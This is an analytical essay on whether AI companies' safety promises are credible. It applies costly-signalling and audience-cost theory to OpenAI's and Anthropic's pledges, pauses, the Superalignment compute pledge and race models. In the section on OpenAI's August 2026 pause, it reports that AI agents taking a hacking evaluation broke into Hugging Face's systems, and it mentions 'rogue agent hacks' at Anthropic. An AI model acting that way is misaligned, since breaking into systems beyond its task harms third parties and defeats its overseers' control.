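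ControlAI also describes how OpenAI's message on regulation has changed. Altman urged Congress to regulate AI in 2023. In 2025 the company warned that regulation would weaken America's position against China and lobbied to override state AI laws. In spring 2026 it endorsed state legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely have shielded it from liability.

Critics replied that the statements fit a position someone could sincerely hold. A person who expects AI to go well if developers take precautions would want the world to be able to pause later, but would also think a pause now would delay great benefits. Such a person could honestly tell one audience about AI's risks and another about its uses in medicine.

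The critics also objected to how ControlAI had quoted Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Asked on CNN whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, Clark first said that the company would keep building. ControlAI ended the quote there, but Clark went on to say that the company had a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and that people might someday want the option of slowing down. Anthropic had also made one small commitment in its post. It would organize discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies about coordination, and publish the results.

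The critics seem right that ControlAI hasn't shown insincerity, at least in Anthropic's case. The contrast between clear research plans and vague talk of a slowdown is weak evidence, since a company controls its own research but not what governments and rivals will agree to. But even if the two quoted sentences are sincere, they don't specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide on it or what the company itself would do. A developer could have published them whether it badly wanted a slowdown or never intended to slow down. An official who wanted to know which was true would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether Anthropic would stop for six months if its two closest rivals did.

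### Seventy-five safety documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "trust", and collected 75 documents from the top 25 results for each company, finishing in July 2025. They used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method that examines how language makes particular power arrangements seem normal. Two of the researchers developed a list of themes, and one of them applied it to all the documents.

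They found that the companies described responsibility for safety as shared with users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would face consequences if a model caused harm. The companies also described safety as an evolving process. This description is probably accurate, but it makes failure hard to identify because a company can present almost any setback as part of learning.

Two OpenAI statements in the collection differ sharply in precision. The company says that its "primary fiduciary duty" (its duty to put someone else's interests first) is to humanity. It also tells business customers that it doesn't train its models on their organizations' data by default. It is much clearer what would break the promise to customers than what would breach the duty to humanity.

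This is only one contrast, and the study can't establish why it exists. De and colleagues read only public documents from three companies, and they warn that their interpretations don't generalize. They couldn't be sure who each document was for, and they didn't test how different readers understood it. Their evidence supports the claim that these companies are vague about accountability, but not the claim that they do this to please several audiences at once.

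### When audiences compare notes

Telling each audience a different story in private is risky because the audiences can compare what they were told. Employees often hear both the internal and the public version, and anyone can read a company's prospectus for investors. A single vague text is safer because everyone sees the same words, although readers can still discover that they understood them differently. Someone who had seen headlines about a pause could then hear Clark say on CNN that Anthropic would keep building.

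Selivanovskikh and colleagues find that ambiguity tends to work less well under critical media coverage or demands for transparency, and when it lasts a long time. The business school faced a concentrated form of this scrutiny from accreditors, who were going to question several panels of staff and could compare their answers. The dean therefore warned everyone to avoid contradictions and settled on one meaning of "international". This made the school's answers consistent, but the staff were no more candid.

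Comparison can also change what an audience assumes when it knows nothing. The vague developer in the table earns 4 only while officials give it the benefit of the doubt. Once officials have seen enough vague statements, they may treat anything short of a clear yes as a no. A developer that would slow down then earns only 1 by being vague, all of it from investors, but 3 by saying yes. A developer that wouldn't slow down earns 3 whether it is vague or honest, and only 1 if it falsely says yes. So officials can believe a clear yes, but only because investors hear it too and hold back some of their money.

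## What makes a promise believable

If a developer says in front of its investors that it would slow down, officials can believe it because saying so loses the developer some of the investors' money. Economists call an act or statement a costly signal when it is believable because another type of sender would find it too expensive. Most safety promises require no sacrifice when a company makes them, so their credibility depends on what the company has already given up or would lose by breaking them.

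### When a cost is informative

A costly signal works if a committed company gains by sending it and an uncommitted one doesn't. Suppose the government's trust is worth 10 to any developer, and a developer can earn it by giving an outside auditor the power to halt training. A committed developer would itself have halted training in most of the cases where the auditor would, so it loses only 4 from the arrangement. An uncommitted developer would lose 15, because the auditor would halt training runs that it wanted to finish. Overall, the committed developer gains 6 and the uncommitted one would lose 5, so only the committed one hires the auditor.

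Expense alone doesn't make a promise believable. If a developer could earn the same trust by giving 5 to a safety charity, both kinds of developer would give, and the government would learn nothing from the gift. If the gift had to be 12, neither kind would give.

The same expense can still distinguish the two kinds if they value trust differently. In the example of the developer with two audiences, partnership with officials was worth 3 to a developer that would slow down and 1 to a developer that wouldn't. If earning that partnership meant spending 2 on a testing laboratory, only a developer that would slow down would spend the money.

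### Sunk costs and hand-tying

Much of the theory comes from research on war. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, asked how leaders can show that they would fight, when leaders who wouldn't have good reason to make the same threat. One way is to pay a sunk cost, such as the expense of mobilizing troops, which they can't recover whatever happens later. The other is hand-tying, in which leaders arrange to suffer an audience cost if they don't follow through, usually by making the threat in public so that voters will punish a retreat.

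The money an AI developer spends on a testing laboratory is a sunk cost. Publishing a promise ties the developer's hands if its staff and customers would resent the company for breaking it.

According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, Fearon's distinction cleared up a confusion between signaling and commitment. Money spent on a laboratory may show that a developer cares about safety, but it won't discourage the developer from breaking a promise next year, because the money is gone either way. Hand-tying changes what the developer would lose by breaking the promise, so it suits a company whose leaders doubt their own future resolve. It is also cheaper for a company that keeps its promise, because that company pays nothing.

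In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they also run a greater risk of war, because a leader who would now like to back down faces too high a penalty for doing so. A developer that had promised to halt at a certain score would have a milder version of this problem if the test turned out to measure the wrong thing. It would have to stop for no good reason or accept the penalty for breaking its word.

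### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on the sender keeping its word. The sender bears a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later, and bears a hand-tying cost later, only if it breaks its word. The other two combinations are installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs fall due immediately, but the sender recovers some or all of them by following through. For example, someone who packs their bags during a quarrel makes their threat to move out more believable, because they have already done part of the work of moving.

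In December 2017 Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, each of whom saw only one kind. They read about a country threatening war over disputed territory and learned that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied the four kinds of cost to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The table lists the report's examples beside Quek's results.

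| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from AI | Credibility at a cost of 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, with no refund | Building facilities to test AI systems | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Verifying AI systems over a long period | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund for following through | Investing in AI models that people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |
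| Hand-tying | Later, only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |

The four groups read differently worded descriptions, so it is more useful to compare results within each row. A cost of 10 made the threat significantly more credible than a cost of 0 in every case except installment costs. A cost of 2 made it more credible only when the sender could get the cost back. Fearon had suggested that a small, half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, and Quek thinks the results support this.

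If AI companies are similar, a developer would get little credit for a small safety grant. It might get more for building some of the safeguards its framework will require at the next threshold, since keeping the promise would then cost less. But this is a guess based on a survey about imaginary countries, in which respondents knew exactly what each signal cost. In an earlier experiment by Quek, senders with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so paying was evidence of resolve, yet receivers backed down equally often whether or not the sender had paid.

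Some of CSET's examples don't clearly meet the condition for a costly signal. CSET lists licensing requirements among sunk costs. Requiring a license may show that a government is serious, but getting one because the law demands it reveals little about a company. Interpretable models, another of its examples, would also appeal to a company that only wanted a better product. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

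Since 2023, developers have provided better cases to study. CSET's cases include Anthropic's decision to delay its model Claude until another company had released something similarly capable, which CSET classed as an installment cost. In April 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, describes how the company published a 244-page report on the model but withheld the model itself from the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology partners so they could strengthen their defenses first.

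The sales Anthropic gave up were an installment cost, meaning one incurred over time. Publishing its reasons also tied its hands a little, because a sudden general release would have been embarrassing. SB 53 ties large developers' hands more firmly by requiring them to follow their own frameworks.

### How vagueness weakens hand-tying

Hand-tying works only if people can tell when the company has broken its promise. The promise holds if

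p × C > G,

where p is the chance that people recognize a breach, C is what a recognized breach costs the company, and G is what the company gains by breaking the promise.

Suppose a company gains G = 30 by breaking a promise and loses C = 50 if people recognize the breach. If people would recognize a breach of a precise promise 80 percent of the time, the company would lose 40 on average by breaking it, so it keeps the promise. If they would recognize a breach of a vague promise only 30 percent of the time, the average loss is 15, so the company breaks it. The chance of recognition has to be above 60 percent for the company to keep its promise.

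To recognize a breach, outsiders have to find out what the company did and then agree that it broke the promise. Suppose they find out 80 percent of the time. With the precise wording they agree on every breach they find out about, but with the vague wording they agree on only three in eight, so they recognize just 30 percent of all breaches. Better wording can't raise that share above 80 percent, and an exact promise about a test score is worth little if the company can hide the score. Going higher would take something like an outside auditor.

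A bigger penalty could make up for vague wording: if C were above 100, even the vague promise would hold. But vague wording also makes false accusations more likely. If critics would accuse the company 10 percent of the time even when it had halted as promised, breaking the promise would raise the company's risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points, and its expected penalty by 10 instead of 15.

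The gain from breaking a promise can also change. Continuing to train might be worth 30 to a developer with a comfortable lead but 45 to one that a rival is about to overtake, and a gain of 45 is enough for the developer to break even the precise promise.

Precise wording can be a costly signal. A company that expects to break its promise would lose 40 under the precise version and 15 under the vague one, so it has a strong reason to choose the latter. A company that expects to keep its promise risks only embarrassment over small lapses, such as Anthropic's evaluations that ran three days late. An exact promise is therefore some evidence of good intentions, while a vague one is weaker evidence of bad intentions, because a committed company that doesn't yet know which test to trust would also avoid naming one.

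### Whether audiences punish broken promises

The cost of a recognized breach is hard to measure, and most of the evidence concerns presidents. In a 2007 study, the political scientist Michael Tomz described a foreign invasion to a national sample of more than a thousand American adults. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, while others read that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the empty threat.

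This shows that people dislike empty threats, but not that they dislike them enough to change a leader's decision. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), point out that Tomz didn't compare audience costs with the costs of going to war. He had evidence about C in the formula, but not about G.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. One reason they give is that leaders think it unwise to make threats that clearly commit them. Another is that the public cares more about what a policy achieves than about whether the leader's words and actions match. They also argue that people care about national honor whether or not the leader has made a threat.

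Historians may find few leaders punished for empty threats because leaders who fear punishment avoid making such threats. But if leaders avoid clear threats altogether, hand-tying may be rare in practice even if it works in theory. A company's lawyers might similarly advise against any promise exact enough to tie its hands.

A pledge to stop training also differs from a threat because it is a promise to refrain from something. Levy and colleagues, in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015), argue that if people punish inconsistency for its own sake, they should also punish leaders who break this kind of promise. Chaudoin (2012) tested how much consistency matters with a survey experiment on trade agreements. People with no opinion on trade policy responded when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement, but those who already favored or opposed free trade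 reacted little.

If this carries over to AI, people who want faster development would forgive a company for dropping a promise to pause, and people who want a halt would object to continued training whether or not the company had promised anything. Audience costs would then come mainly from the undecided. But the undecided have no vote on who runs the company, so any serious penalty would probably have to come from staff, customers, investors or regulators.

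### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In August 2026, articles from several news outlets, including *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training. OpenAI's pages confirm the pause, but they don't support the claim that it came after the company rated a model "Critical".

Critical is the highest threshold in OpenAI's voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

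AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it secured its own systems. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed the two-week pause and said the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

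The company restarted a large run on August 28 and didn't rate Astra Critical until September 1 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). So the break-in led to the two-week pause, while the suspicion about Astra led to further restrictions and probably contributed to the longer delay.

It isn't clear how much the framework constrained OpenAI. The company acted before it had confirmed that Astra was Critical, which is earlier than the quoted promise required. But it continued some work on Astra, although "halt further development" sounds like a complete stop. OpenAI could reply that it had already specified the necessary standards, in which case the promise allowed it to continue. Because OpenAI writes those standards itself, an outsider would struggle to show a breach.

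OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connected the slowdown to earlier promises. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outpacing safety. The promises may have had some influence on the decision, though a chief executive would probably want to describe it that way even if they hadn't.

The pause is still more informative than a phrase like "safety comes first" because it showed that OpenAI would give up at least two weeks of some training in those circumstances. OpenAI wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It did estimate that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use to run. This is an installment cost, which will continue for as long as the monitoring does.

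However, an uncommitted developer might have paused too. Any company whose AI agents had just broken into another company's systems would want to prevent a second break-in, if only to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. The longer delay to the largest run is better evidence of commitment, because OpenAI said it wanted both better security and more evidence that its models would behave as intended. But outsiders know about the delay mainly from OpenAI.

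Pausing may also become less informative as more companies do it. In mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By September 2 it had revealed a temporary pause of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Once two leading developers have paused, a third might copy them just to avoid looking reckless.

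OpenAI paused again in September. In late October it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A company that only wanted good publicity would find each further pause harder to justify, especially if it was losing ground to a rival that kept training.

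## Safety promises as signals to staff and recruits

Employees can check some of a company's promises for themselves. OpenAI's researchers, for example, can see whether their own training runs have stopped, while outsiders depend largely on the company for details of its training pauses. Safety promises also help companies recruit. Few people know how to train the most capable AI models, and many of them choose an employer partly for its mission. A researcher who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic may refuse to help build it except at a company that promises to be careful.

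### What a stated purpose is worth to an employer

*Why Do Firms Have "Purpose"?* (Henderson and Van den Steen, 2015) offers a theory of how a social purpose can raise profits. In this theory, people who care about doing good choose to work at companies with such a purpose. Working there lets them show others and themselves what kind of people they are, which they value enough to work harder or accept lower pay.

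Suppose a researcher could earn $500,000 at any developer, but would give up $60,000 to be known as someone who builds AI responsibly. A developer with a reputation for caution could hire that researcher for $450,000. People who don't care about the reputation would take the higher salary elsewhere, which is partly why accepting the job is a sign that someone does. If caution costs the developer $30,000 per researcher in lost sales, the developer still gains $20,000 per researcher.

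The theory works only if a company's purpose, like other costly signals, costs it money. If the theory is right, recruits shouldn't accept lower pay in return for statements that cost the company little.

Burbano ran the first experiment in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do very short tasks for small payments. She posed as an employer and told some workers, but not others, about the company's gifts to charity. All of them then marked which payments, from 0 to 30 cents, they would accept for a one-minute task. Burbano drew a payment at random and gave the task only to workers who had said they would accept it, so anyone who overstated the lowest payment they would take risked losing the work.

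Among the 434 workers in the final sample, those who read about the charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the rest, a difference of about 11 percent that was only marginally significant. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. Among workers who did not read about the charity, those with perfect ratings asked for about 7 cents more than the others. Reading about the charity removed about 6 cents of that premium.

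The second experiment used a much vaguer message. A real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a "positive impact on the broader community and on the environment" and hoped applicants shared its goals. The message included no specific actions or deadlines. Applicants who saw it bid $73 on average, 44 percent less than the $131 average among those who didn't.

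That figure probably overstates the effect. The study had only 79 applicants, and a few very high bids pulled up the average of the group that saw no message. When Burbano left out extreme bids and adjusted for differences between applicants, the gap fell from $57 to around $30. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may have impressed some applicants more than the part about the environment did. Still, the company seems to have saved money by including a statement it could hardly have broken.

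Burbano's survey after the first experiment suggests a reason. Of the workers who had read about the charity, 45 percent agreed that it was a sign the employer would pay the promised bonus. Workers may therefore treat a company's promises to the world as evidence of how it will treat them. A freelancer with a few days' work at stake has little reason to investigate further, but an AI researcher considering a job for several years has more, and can ask people who already work there.

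Signaling social responsibility to staff may also backfire. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24 percent more of them shirked when the employer introduced a social-responsibility program. In an earlier, larger version of the study, described by Chicago Booth, workers transcribed images and received part of their pay in advance, so they could cheat by reporting that an image was unreadable. List and Momeni attribute the shirking to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. It isn't clear that this applies to AI researchers, but a person who feels virtuous for working at a "safety company" might conceivably be slower to question what the company does.

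### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was partly a recruiting notice. In it, OpenAI encouraged machine-learning experts who had never worked on the problem to "make the switch", and promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

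The announcement left the schedule for this promise open, even though the number makes it look precise. When the pledge came up again, people described it as a share of a different total. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a source familiar with the team said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The source offered three possible schedules, shown in the first three rows below. The fourth row is one possible reading of a U.S. Senate (2024) letter that asked whether OpenAI would honor its pledge of 20 percent of "its computing resources". The numbers are invented and assume that OpenAI's computing power in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total capacity doubled every year afterwards.

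| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent of the 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Nearly all of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20 percent of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. Someone who remembered the pledge as "20 percent for safety" would probably have had the last row in mind, although the phrase "secured to date" rules that row out. As OpenAI bought more chips, a fixed amount from 2023 became a smaller share of what it owned.

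The lack of a schedule hurt the team most while the team still existed. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The team still published research on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn doesn't say how much the team did receive, so it may have been getting the 5 percent a year in the second row. Under the third row, the team couldn't have shown a breach until the four years ended in July 2027.

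OpenAI disbanded the team sooner than that. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led it together, left the company in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* also reported his posts. After the two left, OpenAI reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members.

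OpenAI's announcement was vague about who would get the promised computing power. One sentence, right after introducing the new team, dedicated it to "this effort". A later sentence dedicated it "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and added that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. Once the new team no longer existed, OpenAI couldn't make up the shortfall to it, but this wording left open whether giving the computing power to other teams would keep the promise.

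In August 2024 OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work company-wide, and that it was still keeping the pledge. NDTV quotes a post in which Sam Altman likewise described the pledge as at least 20 percent for "safety efforts across the entire company".

The announcement supports part of this reply, because it mentioned other teams, but it doesn't support counting all safety work toward the 20 percent. OpenAI had said Superalignment would add to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, so a reader in 2023 would hardly have expected the existing work to use up that share. The wider definition makes the pledge much easier to keep, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept it without knowing how the company divides its computing power and what it labels as safety.

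A firmer promise would have committed a fixed number of chips to the Superalignment team each quarter until July 2027 and named the executive who had to release them. OpenAI might reasonably have objected that it couldn't predict what the research would need, but it could still have set a minimum for the first year, when it was least uncertain.

### Relying on Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's critics make a related complaint about the company's promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. They say that people took jobs at Anthropic, or supported it in other ways, because they believed the promise was binding. Researchers who joined for that reason can't recover the years they spent there, even if the company later announces a change. The critics also say that senior employees encouraged the belief by describing the policy as a firm commitment, and that Anthropic benefited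 from this impression and did little to correct it.

Anthropic says it always meant the policy to change as the company learned more. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version and wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, thinks binding promises are a mistake when a company knows too little to choose them well. One senior employee had publicly defended the policy as a clear statement of where the company would have to stop. He says he never meant that those stopping points were fixed.

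Both sides have a point, and how much someone was entitled to rely on the promise depends partly on when they joined. A recruit in late 2023 could read only the original escape clause, which was for extreme emergencies. By 2025 recruits could read the broader clause, which gave them clearer warning. But they couldn't tell from the company's right to revise the policy how readily it would do so, and they would naturally have asked the people who worked there.

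Some assurances never became written policy. At least two early investors came away from conversations with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing that the company wouldn't release models that advanced the state of the art. After it began releasing such models in 2024, some employees said it had never explicitly committed not to, and there is no written wording for the two sides to argue over. The evidence that anyone relied on either promise is mainly individual accounts, which can't show how many people would otherwise have stayed away.

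Many of the critics object that Anthropic gained staff and goodwill from a promise and then treated the promise as much weaker than the people it had won over understood. They give the company credit for announcing the change before it had to decide whether to pause, and they don't generally think it should have kept a bad rule just because it had promised to.

### Reporting a breach from inside

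An employee who thinks the company is breaking its word can also complain without resigning. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic promised a process for staff to anonymously report possible noncompliance to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. It also promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting and to create a way to take complaints about the officer to the board.

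Reporting a breach works well when the duty is exact. An employee who noticed that the evaluations ran three days late only had to report two dates. An employee who thinks the safeguards on a new model aren't "adequate" has a harder task, because the officer can reply that they are, and may even have approved them. The report then becomes a professional disagreement, which the more junior person will usually lose.

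The earlier example of a company deciding whether to break a promise shows how little staff reports might help. If the reports revealed every breach, but people still agreed on only three in eight under the vague wording, recognition would rise from 30 to 37.5 percent, well short of the 60 percent needed to make the company keep its promise. With the precise wording, the same reports would raise recognition from 80 to 100 percent.

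Staff can challenge a vague safety promise more effectively when they have evidence that outsiders lack. If a manager writes in an internal message that the safeguards are inadequate and releases the model anyway, the promise's vague wording no longer protects anyone. A reporting channel to the board could be valuable in such a case. It is less useful for the goals that replaced some of Anthropic's commitments in 2026, because the company can say that missing a goal isn't noncompliance.

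The Superalignment team would have faced the same difficulty with such a channel. Its members knew better than any outsider how few chips they had, but they couldn't point to a date by which OpenAI owed them more.

### Whether staff enforce promises or leave

OpenAI's staff have shown they can overturn a board decision. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, the staff rebelled, and he was back within days. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, lost his seat on the board and never returned to work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team had more trouble getting chips after these events, although another said it had had trouble from the beginning.

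There was no comparable revolt over the 20 percent computing pledge. The team was small, and colleagues elsewhere in the company presumably wanted the same chips. Staff who cared about the pledge mostly left. By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). They didn't all leave because of computing power, and Kokotajlo himself left because he had lost trust in the company's leaders.

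OpenAI had also made it expensive for people to explain why they were leaving. Its exit agreements banned criticism of the company, and anyone who refused to sign or broke the ban could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was removing it. Anthropic had also banned criticism in some severance agreements, and changed its practice in July 2024 after public complaints. Terms like these weaken the main penalty staff can impose, because outsiders learn very little from a resignation without an explanation.

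The departures brought OpenAI bad publicity, and the senators' letter followed within months. But OpenAI responded by restating the pledge in a form that was easier to keep, and the Superalignment team never got its promised chips. Departures can also make later promises easier to break, since the people most willing to leave over safety are probably the ones who would have objected most if they had stayed. Kahn's sources said that after Sutskever left, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its share of the chips.

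OpenAI has continued to reorganize its safety work. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified at a trial in May 2026 that she left after the company told her it was dissolving her team, AGI Readiness, in late 2024 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI had offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. In July 2026 the company merged safety with research as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan (2026).

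The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Merging a safety team into another team might even give its staff more influence over research. But people who joined for a particular team's mission depend on that team continuing to exist, and companies rarely promise that it will.

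Staff seem better at exposing broken promises than at enforcing them, at least when only a small group cares about the promise. But the threat of staff leaving may have prevented breaches, and the public record would not show those cases. Recruits probably have more bargaining power before they sign than afterwards. A candidate for the Superalignment team, for example, could have asked how many chips the team would get in its first three months.

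## Promising to stop while rivals keep going

The recruits who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause most needed the company to keep it if its models became dangerous while its safeguards weren't ready and its rivals were still training. Keeping the promise would also hurt the company most in that situation. A developer can't know in advance whether it will face that situation, or what stopping would achieve if it did, so it has to choose between binding itself early and deciding later.

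### Commitment and flexibility

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why someone might deliberately limit their own choices. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so a seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept it. The bet works because the seller knows about it and can still lower the price. If the seller had already made a similar bet against selling for as little as $16,000, there would be no sale.

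Spencer and Brander's *Pre-commitment and Flexibility* (1992) weighs the advantage of committing first against the value of staying flexible under uncertainty. A simple case shows the advantage. Two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm commits to 6 units first, the other does best by making only 3, and the first firm earns 18.

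When demand is uncertain, a firm that waits can learn how strong demand is before it decides. If the 12 is equally likely to be 9 or 15, two firms that wait earn 17 each on average, which is still less than the 18 a firm earns on average by committing first. If it is equally likely to be 6 or 18, they earn 20 each on average, so waiting is better. Committing first is therefore more profitable when demand is predictable enough and the rival will respond to the commitment.

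A developer that promises to stop training may encourage its rivals to press ahead, whereas a firm that commits to producing more causes its rival to cut back. The developer gains only if its rivals respond by being more careful, or if a government responds by restraining them.

A company may also want to bind itself because it distrusts its own future judgment. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member described the old policy as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did to hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a saver who will learn later how much they need to spend but will also be tempted to spend too much, when no rule can separate the two. The best rule always includes a minimum level of saving, and under some conditions that minimum is the whole rule. The equivalent for a developer would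 be a minimum set of safeguards that it could exceed but never drop below.

### A race with a promise added

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, or how much each team minds losing.

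Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time.

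The race is safer when the leader is further ahead or the teams are less hostile to one another. Extra teams can make it more dangerous, partly because they tend to narrow the gap at the top. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to get ahead. This is a mild argument against publishing capability scores, but not against publishing safeguards.

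The teams in the paper's model cannot make promises, but it is easy to add one. If the leader commits to a safety level of 1, the other team can win with safety just under 0.9, so it has no reason to go lower. The risk of disaster falls from 80 percent to about 10 percent, and the leader's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45 even though it loses the race. If enmity were 0.9, the promise would still make the race much safer, but the leader's payoff would fall slightly, from 0.11 to 0.09, because it would mind losing so much.

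A third team can undo all of this. Suppose it is 0.1 behind the second team, with enmity back at 0.5. Once the leader has bound itself, the other two race each other and the winner's safety is 0.2 again, so the risk is still 80 percent. The leader's payoff has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1.

Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026 that a pause by one developer would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation the company wanted (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic thought checking would be hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

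The model leaves out governments, though, and a leading company that stopped might alarm them into acting. It also has a single finish line, so a team that falls behind can never catch up.

### When a precise pledge stops paying

In this example with invented numbers, a company can make a precise pledge to stop, which earns it trust worth 10, or a vague one, which earns it trust worth 6. With probability q, its models reach the trigger for stopping while rivals continue. The company would then lose 60 by stopping, 30 by breaking the precise pledge or 5 by breaking the vague one, so it would break either pledge. On average, the precise pledge is therefore worth 10 − 30q and the vague one 6 − 5q.

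| Chance that the trigger arrives while rivals continue | Value of the precise pledge | Value of the vague pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 5.75 |
| 0.10 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.16 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 | −2.0 | 4.0 |

A company that thinks the trigger is far off will choose precise wording. As its models get closer to the trigger, the company will want to soften the wording, even if it cares about safety as much as before.

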